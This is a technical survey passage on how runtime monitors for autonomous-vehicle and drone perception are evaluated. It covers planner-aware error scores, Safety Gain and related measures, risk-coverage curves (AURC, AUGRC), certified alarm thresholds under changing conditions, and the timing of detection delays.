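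A perception error that changes the plan a lot can be less dangerous than one that barely changes it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives examples of both. In one case, a vehicle makes a wide, harmless detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. In another, an error makes the vehicle swerve slightly and hit a real cone. An error can also leave the plan unchanged but distort the reasons for it, for example when phantom cones on both sides make a clear road look like a narrow gap.

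Li and Yang therefore compare the planner's preferences. Many planners give each possible manoeuvre a utility, a number that rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions. Let a* be the manoeuvre with the highest utility U when the planner knows the true objects. For every alternative a, their measure, called TIP after the paper's title, computes

change = (U(a*) − U(a) with perceived objects) − (U(a*) − U(a) with true objects).

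The TIP score is the lowest of these changes. It is zero if the error doesn't weaken the planner's preference for a* over any alternative, and becomes more negative the more the error pushes the planner towards a worse choice.

In an example from the paper, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10, a hard stop carries a penalty of 5, and continuing along a clear path carries none. The cone stands at the roadside, but perception places it in the vehicle's path. Continuing is 5 points better than stopping given the cone's true position but 5 points worse given its perceived position, so the TIP score is −10.

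TIP measures how badly an error distorts the planner's evaluations, which isn't the same as the harm that follows. Suppose we change the example so that hitting the cone carries a penalty of 100. The phantom cone now scores −100, and so does the opposite error, in which perception places a real obstacle safely at the roadside. But the phantom causes only a needless stop, with a penalty of 5, while the opposite error causes a collision, with a penalty 95 higher than stopping would have had.

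TIP captures some things that simpler measures don't. In one test, Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the view of a vehicle driving at 14 m/s that needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL and a distance-weighted detection score both rated a miss as worse the closer the obstacle was. TIP gave the worst score to a miss at 30 metres, because that was the last point at which detecting the obstacle could have prevented the collision. A miss at 20 metres still matters, because braking from there would cut the impact speed to roughly 9 m/s. Its score therefore depends on whether the planner's utility is higher for a slow collision than for a fast one.

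Li and Yang also showed ten human drivers 258 pairs of scenes in which the measures ranked the errors differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over PKL in 61% of comparisons, and with TIP over a standard detection score in 82%. This is some evidence that TIP matches human judgement, but Li and Yang didn't check the scores against actual collisions.

### Judging the decision against the true scene

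A further step is to run the planner on the perceived objects and then work out what its decision costs in the true scene. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, use this approach to ask when it pays to run a detector on a sharper version of an image. They pass the outputs from a low-resolution and a high-resolution image to the same controller and compute

decision value = loss from the low-resolution decision − loss from the high-resolution decision.

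The simplest controller maps each detected object to a position on the road and checks whether any are in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. It then chooses between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. The loss uses the objects' true positions to penalise too little braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command.

In one frame, the sharper image let the detector find a bus it had missed. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the system placed it inside, so the controller braked hard. The decision became worse even though detection had improved. For this controller, the sharper image changed the loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across the datasets and controllers that Cong and Luong tested, 34% to 62% of the changes in loss were increases. On one dataset, in 25% to 51% of the frames where both the detection measures and the decision value changed, one improved while the other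 worsened.

The same loss could be used to label test data for a monitor. A frame would count as faulty if the decision based on perception had a much higher loss than the decision based on the true objects. This would separate the needless stop from the collision in the cone example. Each label would still cover only one decision, though, and a vehicle that brakes wrongly for one frame may recover in the next. Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception can help one controller and harm another, so the labels would be valid only for the planner used to produce them.

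All these measures need the true scene, so they can't run in a moving vehicle. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a substitute that can. When a monitor detects a perception failure, the method builds another plausible version of the surroundings and compares how risky the current plan is in each version. The vehicle triggers a safety manoeuvre only if the failure makes the plan much riskier. In tests on recorded driving, the method's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best alternative.

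A planner-aware score is not necessarily a better predictor of driving performance than a simple one. In the CARLA tests of object detectors described earlier, average precision predicted driving performance better than the planner-aware score did.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The measures so far score perception errors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines a way to score a monitor's response to them. It assigns two rewards to every state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The safety reward is high when nobody is in danger and low in a collision, and the mission reward measures progress on the task. A prediction's safety return and mission return are the sums of the respective rewards from the next time step to the end of the run.

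Let f be the perception system, m its monitor and f* an imaginary perception system that never errs. Averaged over the situations that the vehicle is likely to meet,

- Safety Gain = safety return of f with m − safety return of f alone
- Residual Hazard = safety return of f* − safety return of f with m
- Availability Cost = mission return of f alone − mission return of f with m

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the progress lost by using the monitor. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the safety return of f* minus that of f alone. This total doesn't depend on the monitor, so it is a useful check on published results.

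Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because that would require predicting everything that could follow each frame. Testers have to choose approximations, and the simplest one counts every error equally. It sets the safety return to 0 if perception is wrong and the monitor doesn't flag it, and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if perception is right and the monitor flags it anyway, and to 1 otherwise. The three measures then become familiar ones with a scaling factor:

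- Safety Gain = share of frames that are faulty × recall
- Residual Hazard = share of frames that are faulty × miss rate
- Availability Cost = share of frames that are sound × false positive rate

For the example vehicle's monitor, Safety Gain is 188 / 3,600,000 = 0.000052, Residual Hazard is 0.000003 and Availability Cost is 0.01. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, these values reflect how rare faults are. They don't show which faults would have hurt someone, and Guerin and colleagues warn that this simple version of the metrics ignores the hazard analysis. If a traffic-sign reader mistakes a stop sign for a 30 limit, that counts as one error, the same as mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit, even though it is more dangerous.

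### Errors or accidents: the pedestrian experiment

Guerin and colleagues scored the same monitor in two ways to test how much the choice of returns matters. In the CARLA simulator, a car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car stops if its detector places a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead or if the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for implausible detections, such as an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times for 220 frames each and degraded the images with effects such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

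| What counts as a failure | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged by detection errors, but when judged by accidents, it removes half the hazard and eliminates 80% of the driving. However, the rows use different units, and part of the contrast comes from how the researchers set up the second test.

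Safety Gain is a share of frames in the top row and effectively a share of runs in the bottom row. Dividing it by the total hazard makes the rows easier to compare. The monitor flagged 76% of the faulty frames (0.187 / 0.247) and prevented 50% of the accidents (0.075 / 0.15). That difference is real, but proportionally smaller than the fall in Safety Gain from 0.187 to 0.075. There were also only about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented four, so the true share prevented could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

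The simulated car stopped instantly, so an alarm one frame before the collision would count as a success. The example vehicle needs about 19 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 6 m/s². Assuming instant stops therefore makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it would be on a road.

Availability Cost is distorted in the other direction, because any braking ended the run and all the remaining frames counted as lost. The monitor wrongly flagged 8.6% of the sound frames (0.065 / 0.753), and few runs could therefore have finished without a false alarm. If the car had lost only the wrongly flagged frames, Availability Cost would have been close to 0.065. A real vehicle would stop and then drive on, so its Availability Cost would depend on how long each stop lasts. Most of the runs also used degraded images, which are much rarer in normal driving.

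This experiment is crude, and only later tests let the fallback change what happens next. It still shows that a monitor with a low false positive rate per frame can cause many interruptions.

### When a false alarm is itself dangerous

A monitor's false alarms can endanger people as well as slow a vehicle down. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a drone that flies about 50 metres above a city and must find a place to make an emergency landing. A neural network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system ranks possible landing zones by hazard. The monitor then re-examines each zone at full image resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road, car or building. If it rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a busy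 road.

The later study by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues scored such a monitor on 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and five degraded copies of each. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195 when scored by whether it rejected unsafe zones. Its Safety Gain was only 0.108, and its Residual Hazard 0.212, when scored by the safety of the zone the drone finally chose.

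These numbers aren't directly comparable either. The 0.805 is recall, not scaled by the share of unsafe zones, and it matches the monitor's average recall in the earlier landing study. The 0.108 is an average improvement in a hazard score, equal to 34% of the total hazard (0.108 / 0.320). So the monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the hazard.

One reason for the gap is that rejecting a safe zone can force the drone into a worse one. The earlier study compared several monitors, and its results for images with shifted pixels, which imitate a camera defect, show this clearly:

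| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Reduction in hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 70% | 14% | 0.134 |
| The same, but also rejects uncertain zones | 81% | 25% | 0.053 |

The stricter monitor had higher recall but made the landings less safe. On brightened images, however, it reduced the hazard score by 0.164, compared with 0.144 for the less strict monitor. How cautious the monitor should be therefore depends on what the fallback does and what alternatives remain, which recall doesn't measure.

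### Returns for single images

Later studies have adopted the three measures but mostly kept the simple returns. Dario and colleagues did so for their runway detector, treating each image as independent. A wrong box counts the same at 3 nautical miles from the runway, where the crew has time to react, as at 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres). They also count a box as wrong if its overlap with the true runway box is less than 70% of the two boxes' combined area. This limit is strict, and they don't derive it from what a landing system can tolerate.

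Even with these returns, the measures are easy to misread, because a monitor can raise its Safety Gain by rejecting more images at random.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Availability Cost | Rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (ODD) | 0.046 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images (OOD) | 0.041 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Network values (OMS) | 0.040 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 24% |

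The detector was wrong on 20% of all images, so the images that the ODD and OOD monitors rejected were hardly worse than average. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would give a Safety Gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' 0.097. Evaluations that report a Safety Gain should therefore also report the gain from random rejection at the same rate.

Salvi and colleagues included a random monitor and scored every monitor twice, once for all missed objects and once for hazardous misses of a stopped car. Their own monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to unreliable detection. They call it fuzzy because an image can fit several rules to different degrees.

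| Monitor | Safety Gain, all misses | Availability Cost, all misses | Safety Gain, hazardous misses | Availability Cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

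Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor can protect against hazardous misses without reducing availability. The table doesn't support the claim about protection, since the monitor caught no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues attribute its low Safety Gain to the test conditions, which already excluded situations where the detector was unreliable. That may be part of the reason, but the test was also too small to tell. Its roughly 2,300 images contained only about 11 hazardous misses, and a monitor that rejected 3% of images at random would catch none of them about 70% of the time.

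The table's Safety Gain and Residual Hazard values should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector and images are the same, but for hazardous misses the total ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The neural network rejected 8% of the images in one comparison and 77% in the other, so its two results seem to come from different versions of the monitor.

Restricting labels to hazardous errors makes the test more relevant to safety, but it can shrink thousands of labelled errors to a handful. A sensible compromise is to report both counts, using all errors to find weak monitors early and hazardous errors for any claim about safety.

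### Who chooses the weights

Someone has to decide how bad each outcome is. In the framework of Guerin and colleagues, the mission reward comes from the system's design and the safety reward from its safety analysis. In practice, researchers often choose the numbers themselves. For the landing drone, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet gave any zone with a road, car or building a hazard of 1. A zone full of trees gets 0.5, one full of people about 0.17, and one with only low vegetation 0. Trees score worse than people because the drone descends by parachute and trees may hide something dangerous below. The researchers explain their choices and say other settings may need different values, but a city authority might well object to the low figure for people.

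The ranking of monitors can depend on such choices. In a hypothetical example, two monitors each supervise 100 landings. Monitor C diverts ten drones from roads to trees, and monitor D diverts six from roads to grass. If roads have a hazard of 1, trees 0.5 and grass 0, C reduces the average hazard by 10 × (1 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.05, and D does better with 6 × (1 − 0) / 100 = 0.06. If trees have a hazard of 0.2 instead, C's reduction rises to 0.08, which is better than D's. The ranking changes when the hazard for trees is 0.4, and the test images can't show whether the correct value is above or below that.

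Planner-aware measures also depend on developers' choices. Li and Yang describe their approach as unbiased because it contains no hand-made rules about which errors matter, but the planner's utility function contains weights for comfort, progress and collisions that its developers chose or tuned to make the vehicle drive well. The same missed car will get different scores in a vehicle that avoids hard braking and one that accepts it. That is reasonable for judging errors in a particular vehicle, but it means a change to the planner can change a monitor's score even if the monitor stays the same.

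The people responsible for the vehicle's safety should therefore set the weights before anyone sees the monitors' results, and explain them in terms of physical outcomes such as impact speed. Developers can then vary the weights over a plausible range and report where the monitors' ranking changes. They should also publish the counts behind the scores, such as collisions prevented, collisions missed and needless stops, so a regulator with different priorities can apply its own weights.

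## Risk–coverage curves and the choice of alarm threshold

After deciding which errors count, developers have to choose the alarm score at which the vehicle stops relying on perception. Research on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, describes this choice with two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the monitor lets the vehicle use perception, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. If the monitor accepts every frame with an alarm score below the threshold,

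- coverage = accepted frames / all frames
- selective risk = total loss on accepted frames / accepted frames

In the simplest version, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0, so selective risk is the error rate among accepted frames. The example vehicle's monitor accepts 3,563,814 of 3.6 million frames, and 12 of the accepted frames are faulty. The monitor's coverage is therefore 99.0%, and its selective risk is 3.4 faulty frames per million, compared with 56 per million without a monitor.

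The loss can also be a danger weight from the hazard analysis. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that when the loss only counts errors, two systems that err at the same places in the ranking have identical curves, even if one system's errors are far more serious.

### A curve from ten predictions

The ten predictions below run from least to most suspicious. In each row, the monitor accepts that prediction and all those above it.

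| Place | Alarm score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | correct | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.10 | correct | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.15 | correct | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.20 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.30 | correct | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.40 | correct | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.55 | correct | 70% | 14% | 10% |
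| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.80 | correct | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.95 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If the safety analysis allows a selective risk of 15%, the highest coverage that meets the limit is 70%, which can be reached with a threshold of 0.6, for example. A limit of 10% reduces coverage to 30%, because the monitor can only reject the error ranked fourth by also rejecting the three correct predictions that follow it.

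If the vehicle needs at least 80% coverage, the lowest possible risk is 22%, at 90% coverage. At 80% coverage, the risk is 25%. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises because each additional correct prediction reduces the share of errors among the accepted predictions. A program that loosens the threshold step by step and stops at the first violation of the 15% limit would therefore stop at 30% coverage and miss the better solution at 70%.

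A developer can also assign a penalty to rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a risk limit, a required coverage and a rejection penalty all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an input if its expected loss is low enough. With a rejection penalty, the cut-off equals that penalty. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong prediction and 1 for a rejection, the system should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. The proof assumes that the system can order inputs by their true expected loss, which real monitors do only roughly.

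### The area under the curve

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often average selective risk over all coverages. This average is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better. For the ten predictions, the AURC is 0.153. Unlike AUTC, it depends only on the order of the scores. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the primary measure for failure detection because it reflects both how often the classifier makes errors and how well the monitor detects them.

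Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the required coverage at random, with all values equally likely. It therefore gives 5% coverage as much weight as 95%, although nobody would run a vehicle that could use only 5% of its frames.

The low coverages also make AURC very sensitive to confident errors, meaning errors with low alarm scores. An error in first place is part of the accepted set at every coverage, and at 10% coverage it is the only accepted prediction, so selective risk there is 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this emphasis excessive. They propose to average the last column of the table instead, which they call generalized risk. It divides the accepted errors by all predictions, not just the accepted ones. The area under its curve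 is the AUGRC. With ten predictions, a single error adds these amounts:

| Place of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| Fourth | 0.110 | 0.065 |
| Seventh | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Tenth | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Moving an error three places in the ranking always changes AUGRC by the same amount, but it changes AURC far more near the top, where predictions look least suspicious. For large datasets, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of an error in AURC as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that look more suspicious than the error. The weight, which has no upper limit, is 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 if 90% of predictions look more suspicious, and 4.6 if 99% do.

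This can reverse a comparison. Suppose system E makes errors in first and tenth place, and system F in fifth and sixth. Both systems are right eight times out of ten, and both monitors have an AUROC of 0.5. AURC, where lower is better, is 0.303 for E and 0.149 for F, while AUGRC is 0.10 for both. Yet at every coverage from 60% to 90%, E accepts one error and F accepts two. E is therefore the better choice for a vehicle that has to run in this range, even though its AURC is about twice F's.

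Some researchers want a metric that emphasizes confident errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a version of AURC as its main summary because these errors stay in the accepted set as the system rejects more predictions. That is a good argument if the system might run at low coverage. But a vehicle's monitor accepts nearly every prediction, so an error made with moderate confidence gets through just as surely as one made with high confidence.

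### AUGRC and its relation to AUROC

AUGRC has a simple formula. Let acc be the share of correct predictions, and AUROC_f the monitor's AUROC when the labels mark wrong predictions. Then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)².

AUGRC is the chance that a random prediction is wrong and looks less suspicious than another random prediction. The first term covers cases where the other prediction is correct, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. For the ten predictions, acc is 0.7 and AUROC_f is 16/21, or 0.762, so AUGRC is 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095.

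The formula also counts the classifier's own errors, which AUROC alone ignores:

| Accuracy | AUROC_f | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

The system with the higher AUROC_f is twice as bad. Even a perfect monitor would only bring its AUGRC down to 0.020.

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on 13 scoring methods and six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, DG-Res rose from eighth place to third, and MCD-PE fell from fifth to seventh. DG-Res had the more accurate classifier and ranked errors better, but MCD-PE still had the better AURC, mainly because a handful of DG-Res's 446 errors had very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset.

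The new rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test images, so the changes are probably not due to chance. But many of the methods scored nearly the same. On the BREEDS dataset, five of the 13 had an AUGRC between 0.00686 and 0.00689, so their order hardly matters in practice.

AUGRC helps most when the candidates include different perception systems. If the perception system stays the same, acc is constant and AUGRC ranks monitors exactly as AUROC does. Monitors A and B, which tied on AUROC although B was close to useless for a vehicle, would therefore also tie on AUGRC. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are irrelevant, which seems necessary for a vehicle.

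*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) applies a similar restriction to AURC. It measures how far two image classifiers' AURC lies above the best possible value for their accuracy. Over all coverages, this excess was 0.025 for ViT and 0.041 for SwinTran. When only coverages above each classifier's own accuracy (about 83%) were counted, the difference almost disappeared (0.0065 for both). So nearly all of ViT's advantage came from lower coverages, which few applications would use.

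That lower limit would not suit the example vehicle, though. Its perception is right in all but one of 18,000 frames, so the area would start at 99.994% coverage, while the vehicle's monitor reaches only 99.0%. A better limit would come from the lowest coverage at which the vehicle is still useful.

### Coverage measures for automotive supervisors

A single number can also describe the coverage at an important point on the curve. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) propose two such measures for supervisors, their word for monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs. Both measures use a test set of ordinary images and outliers, and count every prediction on an outlier as wrong.

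- Coverage breakpoint at performance level (CBPL) is the coverage at which the accepted images reach the accuracy that the network had on ordinary images alone.
- Coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection (CBFAD) is the coverage at which the supervisor has rejected every outlier.

In one test, the network had an accuracy of 91.9% on CIFAR-10, and the outliers were an equal number of pictures from Tiny ImageNet. A supervisor that used the network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.857. But its CBPL was only 0.23, so to restore the original accuracy, it had to reject more than half of the pictures that the network would have classified correctly. Its CBFAD was 0, so it could not reject all the outliers without rejecting everything.

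The other tests used simulated motorway images, with fog or city streets as outliers. The supervisor separated both kinds of outlier perfectly from the ordinary images, with an AUROC of 1, yet CBFAD was 0.5 for fog and 0.62 for city streets. These values are the shares of ordinary images in the two test sets (788 of 1,575 and 788 of 1,276), so a CBFAD means little unless the evaluation also states the proportion of outliers. A single mislabelled outlier can also reduce CBFAD to zero.

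CBPL has a different weakness, which became clear when Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network in three ways:

| Network accuracy | Supervisor AUROC | CBPL |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.466 |
| 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.415 |
| 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.418 |

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) found that better training improved the network's accuracy and the supervisor's AUROC but worsened CBPL, because CBPL's target is based on the network's own accuracy. They therefore also measured coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%, and this coverage generally rose with network accuracy. A fixed target is also closer to what a safety analysis would specify.

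Some of the values in the 2022 study look too high. On a test set with equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images, CBPL can't exceed 50%, because the network doesn't have enough correct predictions to keep its original accuracy over a larger set. On the same set, coverage at 10% error can't exceed 55.6%, even for a perfect network. The study reports values up to 52.9% and 57.0%, respectively, so its calculation or test mix must differ from the description. The comparisons between networks may still hold, but the absolute values need caution.

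The same study also found that versions of a retrained network could differ in supervisor AUROC by up to 10 points on one outlier set and 20 on another, even when their accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Developers should therefore choose the threshold again after every update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### Errors in computing the curve

Two programs can give different AURCs for the same scores. Jaeger and colleagues found two mistakes in published code. One program treated predictions with equal scores as separate steps, so the result depended on their order in the file. Suppose a monitor can only output flag or no flag, and it leaves the first seven of the ten predictions unflagged. One of the seven is wrong. It adds 0.293 to AURC if it is listed first among the seven, but only 0.048 if it is listed last. The malware study avoids this by assigning every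 prediction in a tied group the group's average error.

The other program had no proper endpoint and let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the monitor could reach. For the flag-or-no-flag monitor, the risk below 70% coverage would be zero instead of 14%, which would make AURC about 0.1 too low. Monitors with coarse scores would benefit most from this error. Jaeger and colleagues instead extend the last known risk to zero coverage.

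*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tries to reproduce a result about language models, shows how hard it is to reconstruct such choices later. The original work reported an AURC of 0.311 for both a yes-or-no signal and a finer count. Computing the area only up to the yes-or-no signal's 73.7% coverage would explain the match, but another published value contradicts this explanation. The reproduction therefore computed the area with and without this cutoff, and some of its conclusions depended on which version it used.

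Small samples add further uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimates of AURC are biased for a finite sample, although they approach the true value as the sample grows. The left end of the curve is especially unreliable. With 1,000 test images, the risk at 1% coverage is calculated from only ten images, so one error changes it by 10 percentage points. An error on the first-ranked image adds as much to AURC as about seven errors at random ranks.

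### A threshold with a guarantee

The curve from ten predictions suggested a threshold with 70% coverage and 14% risk, but the seven accepted predictions are weak evidence. One error in seven is still plausible, with a chance of 5%, if the true error rate is 52%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this kind of calculation into a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed selective risk:

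1. Set aside labelled predictions that played no part in training the network or the monitor, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose a candidate threshold, and count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still be plausible.
4. If the bound is below the risk limit, try a threshold that accepts more. Otherwise, try one that accepts fewer.
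5. Repeat until the search ends, and use the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound meets the limit.

Trying several thresholds increases the chance that one of them looks good by luck, so each bound has to be stricter. A binary search over 1,000 predictions takes about ten trials. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each one is allowed a 0.5% chance of error.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certifies thresholds for an image classifier with 92.9% accuracy. It fixes 315 combinations of scoring method, threshold and sample size in advance and requires all their bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% therefore takes 171 accepted images without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

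With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit, the best of the five scoring methods accepted 84.8% of the test images, and predictions were wrong on 2.05% of those. Gogulapati warns against confusing the limit, the bound and the observed error rate. The observed rate was well below the limit because the bound has to allow for the chance that the calibration sample understates the true error rate. With only 250 images, the two methods that ranked errors worst couldn't certify any threshold at 5%.

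The coverage a monitor can certify at a fixed risk is a useful measure for comparing monitors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it for software that identifies molecules. Other methods give weaker guarantees and need less data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the chance that the next accepted prediction is wrong, on average over possible calibration sets. Its proof relies on the chosen threshold changing little when the data change by one example.

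These methods assume that calibration examples are independent, or at least interchangeable, which consecutive video frames are not. The example vehicle would also need almost 900,000 independent accepted frames with no errors to certify a selective risk of 3.4 per million at a single threshold. Calibrating on whole drives deals with the dependence between frames but leaves far fewer examples.

### When conditions change

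A guarantee on selective risk is an average over the conditions in the calibration data. A monitor could meet a 1% limit with an error rate of 0.5% on clear days and 20% in fog, if fog is rare enough. If the vehicle then moves to a foggy coast, the same threshold no longer meets the limit, and this can't be detected from the certificate.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured such a failure for a system that classifies user requests. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact new mix restored it to 93.5%, but coverage was then only 45.5%. Performance was harder to repair when the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same, a change that can't be detected from the inputs alone. Even with new labels, the system had to give up about half its coverage after a small change of this kind,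 and it rejected everything after a larger one.

One precaution is to choose a threshold for each condition and use the strictest. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested this. Under a controlled change in conditions, certified thresholds exceeded their risk limit in 11% to 30% of runs. Using the strictest threshold across groups reduced this to between 0% and 7%, but coverage at a 10% risk limit fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had only 200 calibration examples, and the hardest group set the threshold for all of them.

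Vehicles have the same difficulty with rare weather. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines certified thresholds for a laser-based object detector and notes that a guarantee for each subset becomes uninformative when the subset holds few examples. Heavy snow at night, for example, may have the least data even though a guarantee matters most there.

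The monitor's ranking of inputs can also get worse, and then no threshold helps much. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that as conditions moved further from the training data, rejecting the most suspicious inputs no longer left the easy ones, so accuracy at each coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that either certifies a threshold for new conditions or refuses to. It assumes that developers can put an upper limit on how much more common any kind of input becomes, and that the link between inputs and errors stays the same. The method never certifies a threshold that rejects everything, since zero errors among zero accepted predictions would otherwise count as a success. Vehicle developers can treat a refusal as a reason not to operate in those conditions until they have more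 data.

### Rejecting frames in a moving vehicle

Selective classification comes from settings in which a rejected input can wait. For example, a doctor can review a rejected scan an hour later without harming the patient. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s has to act during every rejected frame, and any action has its own risks. Selective risk excludes these risks because it covers only accepted frames. A stricter threshold can therefore lower selective risk and still cause more accidents. Similarly, the landing drone's stricter monitor rejected more unsafe zones but made some landings less safe.

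The penalty that Franc and colleagues assign to rejection is a partial remedy. Only about one in 190 of the frames that the example monitor rejects is faulty, so the monitor is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty frame does more than about 190 times as much harm as rejecting a frame. But the harm from a rejection varies. The first rejected frame may trigger hard braking in front of a lorry, while the next fifty do almost no harm because the vehicle is already slowing down.

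Coverage per frame is a poor measure of how the vehicle drives because it ignores how false alarms are spread over time. The monitor wrongly flags 35,998 frames in 100 hours, which gives 99.0% coverage however those frames are distributed. If they form one block, the vehicle loses one hour, perhaps while it stands at the roadside with a dirty camera. The vehicle is unusable if they are isolated frames spread evenly over the drive, because the monitor then raises a false alarm every ten seconds.

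Like AUROC, the risk–coverage curve doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Henriksson and colleagues noted in 2019 that their supervisors evaluated each image separately, although the driving images formed a time series that could have improved detection.

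## Measuring whether the alarm comes in time

To test timing, researchers need whole recordings in their original order, with a mark at the moment each fault begins. The detection delay is the time from that moment to the alarm. The longest acceptable delay depends on how far away the danger is and how long the machine takes to become safe, so the same delay can be short enough for an obstacle at 50 metres but too long for one at 40.

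### Where the time goes

The example vehicle's monitor misses the first 1.2 seconds of the fault. Suppose that low sun dazzles the camera, and the detector loses a stopped car 40 metres ahead. The delay could arise like this:

| Stage | Duration | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm score climbs to the threshold | 0.7 s | 10.5 m |
| A filter waits for five suspicious frames in a row | 0.4 s | 6 m |
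| The monitor finishes its calculation | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| The fallback starts and brake pressure builds up | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| The vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill | 2.5 s | 18.75 m |
| Total | 4.0 s | 41.25 m |

The vehicle needs 41.25 metres and has 40, so it hits the car.

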